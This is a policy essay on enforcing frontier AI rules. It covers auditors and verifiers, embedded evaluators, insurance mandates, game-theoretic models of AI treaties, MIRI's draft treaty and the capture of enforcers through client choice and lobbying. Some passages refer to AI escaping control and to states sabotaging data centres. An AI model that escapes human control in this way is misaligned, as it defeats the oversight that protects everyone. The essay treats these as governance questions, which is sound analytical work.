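The cost of auditing should not be an obstacle. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, wants $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, a team of 20 auditors would cost a little over $9 million a year, while a developer large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be spending an average of more than $3 billion a year on AI.

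An IVO's work would be harder to repeat than a pollution audit in Gujarat, where a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second team could rerun a test of whether an AI model helps with cyber attacks if the developer had kept that version of the model. But much of an IVO's work would involve judging matters such as whether a company's managers take warnings seriously, and two honest teams could disagree about that.

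Even so, checking a sample of the repeatable tests would help. If an auditor falsified ten test results and a second team reran a random 20% of all the tests, the team would have about an 89% chance of rerunning at least one of the falsified tests, well above the 33% that a verifier with three clients would need.

Honest reports also need a regulator that acts on them. Plants in Gujarat feared penalties, but under SB 813 a Californian developer that gets a bad report faces no penalty and may not have to show the report to anybody. Better auditors would give the developer better information but might not change its behaviour.

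### The case for letting developers choose

Defenders of the current model also argue that auditors need developers' cooperation. An outsider can't assess a frontier model properly without seeing unpublished test results, security arrangements and perhaps the model's internal workings. A developer will share these more readily with a team it knows and trusts to keep them from its rivals. If the government assigns an auditor the developer doesn't know, the developer can provide only the minimum the law requires, slowly and without explanation.

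This is a good argument against assigning auditors who have no legal powers. It is weaker if auditors have a right to unredacted records, as they would under the FRONTIER Act, and the developer faces fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A compromise would let the developer reject one or two names for reasons such as a conflict with a competitor, but the developer couldn't choose the auditor or dismiss it for several years.

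Expert auditors are also hard to find, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, suggests combining accountants, security testers, academics and people from safety non-profits in one team. He says in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) that AVERI wants to shape auditing standards and policy but won't conduct audits itself. AVERI therefore has no audit contracts with developers to lose.

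AVERI still has ties to people with an interest in the results of audits. Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years. The institute had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, from donors including Fathom and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the AI insurer described earlier. The insurer would benefit from credible audits because it has to check whether customers follow its standards. Current and former employees of frontier developers, though not executives, have also donated, and some presumably own shares in those companies. These interests are much less direct than an auditor's fee, and some favour strict audits, since an insurer loses money when an audit misses a fault.

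### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for embedding third-party evaluators in frontier AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

An embedded evaluator could learn much more than an annual auditor by watching training runs in progress and hearing staff disagree about a risk before the company settled on an official explanation. But the pledges were voluntary, so unless a contract prevented it, either company could choose the evaluators, limit what they saw or end their access. The evaluators' independence would depend heavily on who paid them and whether they could publish a warning, or take one to the government, without permission.

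Long contact can also make inspectors sympathetic to the people they inspect. American bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. He found its staff too deferential to the banks, even though they worked for a public body and did not depend on the banks for their jobs. Rotating AI evaluators between companies might reduce the problem, though each new team would need time to learn how the company it was evaluating worked.

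### Replacing verifiers with insurers

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that IVOs have the wrong incentives because developers would typically select and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by getting it wrong. The essay wrongly says that SB 813 failed. Newsom signed a rewritten version, and the essay's objection applies to that law too.

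An insurer has a stronger reason than a verifier to look for faults. Suppose a hidden fault raises the chance of a covered catastrophe by one percentage point. An insurer with a $2 billion policy faces an extra $20 million in expected claims, even if nobody discovers that it missed the fault. A verifier that missed the same fault would lose money only if somebody traced the failure to its report.

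But the developer would usually choose and pay its insurer as well, and could look for one that asked fewer questions. The insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, and many insurers are excluding AI risks instead of assessing them. An insurance mandate would first have to create a market of insurers willing to cover frontier developers.

Insurance would not remove the need for auditors either, because an insurer has to know what happens inside a developer before it can price the risk. Brundage expects insurers to demand audits for this reason. If the insurer hired the auditor, the client would want to hear bad news, at least before it sold the policy. Afterwards, the insurer might prefer to keep a damaging report private, since victims could use it in court. A law could deal with that by requiring the auditor to send its report to the insurer and the regulator on the same day.

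## International agreements and the states that would enforce them

When an auditor reports a serious fault, a government can fine the developer or stop its work. No authority can do the same to the United States or China. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but both countries can veto them. States that joined an AI treaty would therefore have to enforce it themselves, against each other and against companies that bring them growth and tax revenue.

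### How many states a treaty can hold

A self-enforcing agreement is a treaty that each member prefers to keep because leaving would cost it more than staying. In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett modelled such treaties, mainly to study pollution. A simplified version for AI has ten identical states. Whenever one of them restrains its AI developers, all ten gain 1, because AI becomes a little safer for everybody. The state that does so also pays a cost, c, in lost growth and military advantage. If k states restrain their developers, the payoffs are:

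member: k − c

outsider: k

Suppose c is 3.5. A state acting alone would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing. Four states acting together gain 0.5 each. If one of them left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop too, and the state that left would get nothing, so it prefers to stay. In a group of five, a member could leave and the other four would continue, so it would get 4 instead of 1.5. The treaty therefore settles at four members, although every state would get 6.5 if all ten joined.

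If AI becomes more valuable and c rises to 6.5, a group needs seven states to break even. The stable group therefore grows to seven, but each member still gains only 0.5.

| Cost of restraint | Stable group | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each state gets if all ten join | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 40% |
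| 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 70% |
| Above 10 | None | – | – | Less than 0 | – |

In this model, therefore, a treaty attracts the most members when restraint is expensive and gains little, and the fewest when cooperation could do the most good, so a long list of members is not a sign of success. If restraint costs more than 10, even a treaty of all ten states would leave everyone worse off. Rising profits from AI push states towards that point, unless the danger grows as fast and makes restraint more valuable too.

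*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) proves the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. Depending on the problem, the limit can be as low as two countries or as high as 200 or more.

The ten-state version assumes that the states are identical, agree about the danger, and can neither punish outsiders nor pay them to join. Real treaties can do both, and models that allow payments, or states that think further ahead, sometimes produce larger groups. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, note that economists based their consensus about small groups on particular numerical examples. The least realistic assumption for AI may be that each outsider reduces the others' payoffs by only 1. If a single outsider could build a system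 that endangered everybody, four careful states might gain nothing from their restraint.

### Why good compliance can mislead

States keep most of the treaties they sign and seldom punish each other for violations. Some political scientists and lawyers conclude that treaties need little enforcement. They think governments break treaties mainly because the terms are vague, because they lack the means to comply, or because of social and economic changes they can't control. If so, the remedies are technical help, openness and discussion.

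Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75% and still makes few mistakes. A member of the school board concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra has probably switched to easier pieces. In the same way, states may comply so well because they sign treaties that require little of them.

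A treaty's depth can be defined as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts the tariffs by 5% will hold if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In this example, even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

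The history of arms control partly fits this argument. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about the number each side already had or was building. The second would have let total nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues view the Montreal Protocol on ozone similarly. In trade, by contrast, governments made increasingly deep commitments and also strengthened enforcement. Under the old rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. Since the World Trade Organization replaced that system in 1995, rulings have taken effect unless every member rejects them.

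The most ambitious arms treaty in the survey, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, also had the most violations. It capped the size of warships, but Japan's battleship Yamato was 95% heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers also exceeded a limit. American officials missed most of the Japanese violations. Domestic politics kept them from responding to several they knew about, as Iklé would have expected.

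Two later treaties are harder to explain with the theory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons required large cuts without strong penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system made those cuts less of a sacrifice than they appear. That is plausible for the 1991 treaty, but the missile treaty came four years before the Soviet Union ended. Evidently, a state's priorities can change enough for it to accept deep cuts without much sacrifice.

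### Whether treaties constrain states or screen them

Political scientists have used a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to test a related question, whether legal promises constrain governments. Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. Each member decides when to accept it. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted the article restricted payments less than others did. She concluded that the promise constrained governments because they feared that breaking it would damage their reputations.

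Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the IMF encouraged countries to prepare before they signed, so those that signed were already likely to comply. After she adjusted for differences that researchers can't observe directly, most of the apparent effect of signing disappeared. She argued that the treaty mainly screened countries, showing which were willing to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered by comparing countries that signed with similar countries that did not, and still found an effect.

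Neither method is conclusive, because comparing similar countries accounts only for the differences that researchers can measure, and von Stein's adjustment depends on assumptions about the differences they can't. Treaties probably change how some states behave and also attract states that would have complied anyway.

An AI treaty that only screened out states unwilling to comply, without changing how its members behaved, would still be useful, because each member would learn which other states were serious. But it would not hold back the state that most wanted to race, which would stay out or insist on terms it could meet without effort. The members' good compliance record would then be weak evidence of whether the treaty could survive a conflict with their interests.

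### The European Union as an enforcer

The European Union comes closest to an authority above states. Its members let a common court rule against them, and Downs and colleagues point out that members strengthened the court's powers when they agreed to closer integration in the early 1990s.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to withdraw it from the European market, and impose a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual sales. For a developer with $50 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, and losing the European market would cost more than that.

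In some ways the Commission has less to lose than Washington. Most frontier developers are American, so European governments collect little of their tax and own few of their shares. But European businesses depend on these developers' models, and a developer can withhold a product, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. President Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies. These losses belong in R in the decision rule, although other parts of the European economy would bear them.

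The EU also wants its own AI industry. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, also has the task of promoting European AI.

The EU has already postponed other parts of the act. Strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. A law that took effect in July moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, The National Law Review reported. Some delay was justified because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Still, a government protecting its own industry would probably have made the same choice, since many European businesses would have had to meet the postponed duties, while the powers that were not postponed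 apply mainly to foreign developers.

Smaller countries have less room to act. Just Security calls them rule-takers and says it is rational for them to wait, because strict rules might only drive companies elsewhere. China is large enough to ignore that risk. Between 2020 and 2023, it restructured its own technology companies in a campaign that cut their market value by trillions of dollars. The campaign shows that a state can act against an industry it profits from, but China was defending its political control, and no foreign government had asked it to act.

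### The dialogue between the United States and China

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel on AI safety. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that talks would begin by November. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

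By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the US-China AI dialogue as established. It would include a direct line for the two governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent also expected them to share how they test advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two countries had reached a narrower understanding on human control over nuclear weapons in 2024. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the new agreement. Kitsch Liao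 of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people.

Neither state would give up much under these commitments. A warning about an escaped system protects the country that sends it as well as the one that receives it, because the sender can explain that it is not attacking. Few generals would want a machine to start a war on its own. The commitments are shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, so both countries may well keep them even without a penalty for breaking them. A line for warnings could still prevent a disastrous misunderstanding, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to.

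The two governments have kept their rivalry separate from the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued its new rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling the technology "almost completely good". Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, an aim broader than the military agreement but just as vague.

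Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggests that they may start with something easier than AI or chips, such as farm trade, to build trust. If they negotiated limits on AI, each country would have other interests at stake in the same talks. The United States might overlook a breach by the other to protect a trade deal, and China might do so in return for chips.

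### Chip suppliers and Gulf investors

Members of a treaty could punish outsiders by denying them chips, and the United States has gathered many of the countries needed to do this into one group. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the minerals, energy, chips and computing that AI needs. Japan and South Korea were among the first members, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the following month. Because the members supply so many essential parts, a joint refusal to sell would hurt almost any developer.

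But the group exists to make AI supplies more secure, and it has no rule about how safely anyone develops AI. Its members profit from selling more chips and building more data centres. They share an interest in supplying each other and, at least when Washington insists, in refusing to supply a rival of the United States.

The Gulf members have a more direct stake. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Abu Dhabi is also the planned site of a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, with OpenAI as a main customer. If the United States limited training at home, the UAE would gain by hosting the work, which would also make its shares safer.

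American export licences reduce this danger, since the campus can't grow without American chips. The US government could therefore use the licences to extend a limit on AI training to Abu Dhabi. The UAE has no such power over the United States and could hardly enforce a limit on American companies.

### A draft treaty and its two main enforcers

Several proposals would go much further than the dialogue. One would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. States would promise not to build weaponised or uncontrollable AI and would share the technology's benefits in return. The Just Security essay, whose author proposed such an agency in 2021, expresses doubt that the comparison fully works. AI is harder to define and easier to hide than nuclear material, and governments created the IAEA while people still felt the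 effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles for a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop development for as long as the danger lasted, potentially for decades, but people could keep using existing AI systems. Its main limits apply to the number of operations in a training run.

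| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, and several 2025 models already exceeded it. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need almost two years to reach 10^24.

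The draft also bans research that would make AI training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today could be trained with fewer than 10^22, and so without approval, in a little over four years.

Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would be present wherever anyone trained a medium-sized model, and either country could refuse permission. Each country would also use its own spies and satellites, and members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections per country each year.

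An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve each of these inspections unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. The draft borrows the idea of such inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it. No member of the convention has ever requested one, even under that easier rule.

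The council could punish violations by demanding more monitoring, taking away hardware or calling for sanctions. These decisions also need unanimity, so either founding member could block a penalty against itself. The draft therefore lets any member act alone if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, that member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards, but a state with a seat on the council could presumably block any criticism of its own action.

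This threat is much more believable against a small country than between the two founders. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents for protective action. China could not bomb a data centre in Virginia without risking nuclear war. It might use a cyber attack instead, but it could not be sure of stopping the project, or of how the United States would respond.

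The rules on leaving are also strict. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and the other members could still attack any dangerous project it started later. In Barrett's model, outsiders benefit from a treaty without taking on its obligations, an advantage the draft tries to remove. The draft again works best against weaker states, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons despite years of sanctions. They mention that the United States and China could put kill switches in each other's data centres, but Nvidia's security objections would apply even more strongly to those.

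The United States would give up its lead in AI, as the draft acknowledges. It would also stop the growth of the companies that supported its economy in 2025, and it might have to pay enormous compensation to the owners of the chips it took. The ban on designing better AI chips would end Nvidia's current business of replacing each generation of chips with a faster one.

China would give up less income but more secrecy, since foreign inspectors would enter its most sensitive computing sites. The ban on research into chip manufacturing would also leave it behind the United States and Taiwan. But the treaty would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, which might matter more to Beijing than anything it lost.

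Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could not join the treaty as an ordinary member because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the rules and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear material. TSMC would lose much of its growth under a treaty that Taiwan had no vote on.

In the decision rule, R and S are very large for both main enforcers when the offender is one of their own companies, and small when the offender is a third country. The treaty would probably be good at stopping others from catching up with the two leaders, but much less good at stopping the leaders themselves. Other countries matter, but they are not the most urgent problem. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would gain perhaps two years if nobody restrained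 the rest of the world.

Scher and colleagues accept that no government had the political will for their treaty in 2025. They suggest working towards it in stages, starting with joint declarations, then secure lines of communication, notice of large training runs and finally binding limits. The channel Bessent described corresponds to an early step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that reliable ways to check compliance could help bring about an agreement, as they have in the past. It also warns that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, could make compliance much harder to check.

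The draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. The naval powers scrapped dozens of ships under that treaty, which shows that governments can accept real losses. But its members also cheated more than those of any other treaty in the survey by Downs and colleagues.

### When restraint serves a state's own interest

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) challenges the assumption made so far that each state would rather race if it could escape punishment. A state that builds a superintelligence it can't control harms itself along with its rivals. The race may therefore be a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it can trust the other to show restraint too. Rational leaders who understood this would need little enforcement, and the prospect of a war over a secret project might deter the rest.

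Whether this is right depends on how likely leaders think a loss of control is. Suppose two states each get 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. But racing by either state might cause a loss of control, which would leave both with −10. If the risk is 10%, a state that races alone can expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint.

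| Chance that a race ends in loss of control | Expected result of racing alone | Result of joint restraint | How sure a state must be that its rival will show restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | 3 | No degree of trust is enough |
| 10% | 2.6 | 3 | 69% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 3 | 31% |

With these invented numbers, the state's preference changes at a risk of about 7%. Below that, it would race even if it trusted its rival completely, and only a penalty would stop it. Above that, restraint is in its own interest, but it still needs assurance that the other side isn't cheating. Inspections can provide that assurance even if nobody is willing to punish a violation, because a state that discovers cheating can resume its own work.

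Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. The people who would sign a treaty seem less worried. A president who thinks AI is almost entirely good is probably in the top row of the table, and a government whose economy depends on AI has a reason to stay in that row.

Fear of a rival's success can also support restraint, even among leaders who don't expect to lose control of AI. A state that thinks it will lose the race has good reason to prefer that nobody wins. The leading state lacks that reason, but it might worry about what a desperate rival would do. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival's project that came close to giving the rival control over them, and that this threat could deter such projects without a treaty. A leading state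 confident that it could hide or defend its data centres would be harder to deter.

The trust dilemma also changes the ten-state model. Suppose restraint brings each state a benefit of 10, but only if all ten take part, because any outsider could cause the disaster. If each state gives up 6.5 by taking part, a complete treaty leaves it 3.5 better off. A state that left would end the benefit for everyone, including itself, so all ten prefer to stay without being threatened. But a single government that doubted the danger could undo the treaty, and the other nine would have to pay or force it to join.

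## How selection changes who enforces

Enforcement of AI rules can weaken even if every auditor, insurer and regulator keeps its original standards, because the lenient ones may end up doing more of the enforcing. This is a selection effect, similar to the way treaties partly select for states that would have complied anyway. It can happen without bribery, so checking each enforcer's honesty would probably miss it.

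### Four filters

Those with leverage over AI development tend to have invested in it. Only somebody who controls the machines can switch them off, and the companies that control most of them, such as Amazon, built them because they expected AI to grow. A company that thought frontier AI too dangerous or overvalued would have built fewer data centres and would now have less computing power to withhold. The power to halt AI work therefore belongs largely to people who were optimistic about AI before being asked to enforce a rule. A law can avoid this by giving leverage to a body that has not invested in AI, as Texas did when its grid operator held up new data centres.

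Regulated firms choose lenient enforcers when they are allowed to choose, as AI developers in California can with their verifiers. They can do this in good faith. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe will think that an auditor who failed the model made a mistake, and will look for one who seems more competent.

Strict enforcers leave the market, or somebody removes them. An insurer that can't judge a risk may stop covering it, and its customers then go to insurers that still do. Many insurers have prepared to stop covering AI risks by writing exclusions. Suppose five insurers estimate the yearly chance of a large claim at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The one that estimates 1% can offer the lowest price, so it gets the business, but it also sees the least reason to inspect. Removal can be faster, as when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use and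 gave the work to other suppliers.

Political influence shapes who gets appointed and what powers they have. A company can't normally pick its regulator, but it can help to elect the politicians who do, recommend people it trusts, and lobby over the new office's budget and legal authority. Sriram Krishnan, for instance, went from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI, to a post as senior AI adviser in the Trump administration, according to Common Dreams' *Who Are the Biggest AI Villains?*

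### A market for auditors, year by year

The effect of client choice is easiest to see in numbers. Take a market in which half of the clients start with strict auditors, who fail 40% of applicants, and half with lenient auditors, who fail 10%. The two groups of clients are equally safe. Each year a fifth of the strict auditors' clients move to lenient ones, and nobody moves the other way. After t years:

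strict auditors' share of clients = 50% × 0.8^t

average failure rate = 10% + 30% × strict auditors' share

| Year | Strict auditors' share | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | 26% | 18% |
| 5 | 16% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 12% |

In five years the average failure rate falls from 25% to about 15%, though no auditor has changed its standard and no client has become safer. An official who saw only the average might think the industry had become safer. Comparing the auditors' failure rates would not settle the matter either, because in practice the clients that leave are mostly the ones that failed, so the strict auditors would be left with better clients and look more lenient. The official would have to send similar clients to strict and lenient auditors, which random assignment does, as in Gujarat. Random assignment would also stop the drift toward lenient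 auditors, because clients could no longer leave.

The fall could be quicker. If strict auditors need a quarter of the market to cover their fixed costs, they close in the fourth year, when their share reaches 20%, and the average failure rate drops to 10% at once. The fall could also be much slower, because a client that fails may fix the fault instead of changing auditors, and long contracts would make it harder to leave. If only 5% of the strict auditors' clients left each year, these auditors would still have 39% of the market after five years, and the average failure rate would be about 22%. The speed of the fall therefore depends heavily on how many clients leave each year, which a regulator could measure by requiring developers to report every change of auditor.

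### Counting attempts at political influence

Political influence leaves more records than the other filters, but most of them only show attempts to influence policy. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political donations, hyping a technology and ignoring existing law, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters stories from the months around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits, between 2023 and 2025. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had compiled in a private discussion forum. Two people coded each article separately, then resolved their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms and only 11 articles without any.

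The number measures what journalists reported, as the coders interpreted it. It depends heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. The categories were also hard to apply. Before discussing their answers, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the most frequent mechanisms involve companies breaking or stretching copyright, privacy and labour law, which a company can do without influencing any official.

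Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the mechanisms changed regulatory outcomes. The results therefore fall short of the standard Carpenter and Moss set for a claim of capture. An official who repeats an industry argument may have heard it from a lobbyist, or may agree with it. The list is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for measuring how much capture there is.

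Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry tries to influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned the management of information, seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies. These counts are weak evidence of how well each channel works. With so few interviews, the gap between seven and ten could easily be chance. Agenda-setting would also be particularly hard to confirm, because a rule that nobody proposes never comes to a vote.

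### Lobbyists and their results

Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to the filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). It was a record quarter for each company. These sums total $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which also make it hard to compare the companies exactly. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in all of 2024 to $6 million in 2025.

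Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The campaign group Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, about six for every ten voting members of Congress.

These sums are tiny for the companies. At its latest rate of profit, Nvidia earns $2.15 million in a little over four minutes, so it would make sense to spend that much even for a small chance of changing one export rule. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly points out that declared spending does not show whether a company got what it wanted, or even which side of a bill it was on. The spending may also partly be a response to the threat of strict rules, since a company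 facing no new rules would have less reason to hire lobbyists. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* notes that the rise came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

Amba Kak co-directs the AI Now Institute and advised the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. In an interview relayed by the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, she said the AI industry had clearly lost its campaign to have Congress block state AI laws. But she thinks its lobbying explains why the federal government has relied on informal signals to companies instead of enforceable rules. Her explanation is plausible, though an administration that disliked regulation for its own reasons might have done the same.

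In the same article, policy analyst Gregory Allen described federal policy as more like letters to individual companies than rules for everyone. In June 2026, for example, officials used export controls to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Such decisions can be strict, and they also make appointments matter more, because an official friendlier to the company could choose not to act.

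### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political funding groups fought over AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races.

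| Network | Spending | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63m | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54m | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them were running in safe seats. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning anyway, it can expect 38 victories without changing any result. Such a group may be seeking access to the winners, which a win rate doesn't measure.

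The best-known contest is just as hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost his congressional primary in June even though his side had spent more. His defeat then mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman abandoned a planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

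Helping a politician win does not guarantee their support either. In Florida the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. But the network may not need many loyal politicians. Most bills need 60 of the US Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so 41 senators can block the creation of a new enforcement agency.

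### Moves between companies and government

People move between industry and government in both directions. Two former members of Andreessen Horowitz besides Krishnan have held posts in the Trump administration, including Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Common Dreams took the names from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry. The group's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) covers officials from the previous administration.

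OpenAI has hired people with contacts in both parties to work on state policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI*. Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Democratic leader in the Senate, will cover the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who worked with the speaker of Georgia's House, will cover the Southeast. France's former digital minister, Cédric O, became a shareholder and adviser at the French AI developer Mistral, according to Birhane and colleagues.

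A list of such moves shows who had the opportunity to exert influence, but not how many comparable officials never worked for the industry or whether those officials decided differently. Governments also need people who understand AI, many of whom have worked at AI companies. A fairer test would compare how officials with and without industry ties handled similar cases, ideally cases assigned at random. That comparison would still leave out people who were never appointed because they seemed too strict.

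### Strict rules that suit incumbents

Metcalf (2025) raises the opposite worry, that incumbents may capture safety rules and use them to burden rivals. Political influence would then select for enforcers who are strict with the wrong companies. If a licence cost $20 million a year to comply with, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. The large developer might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

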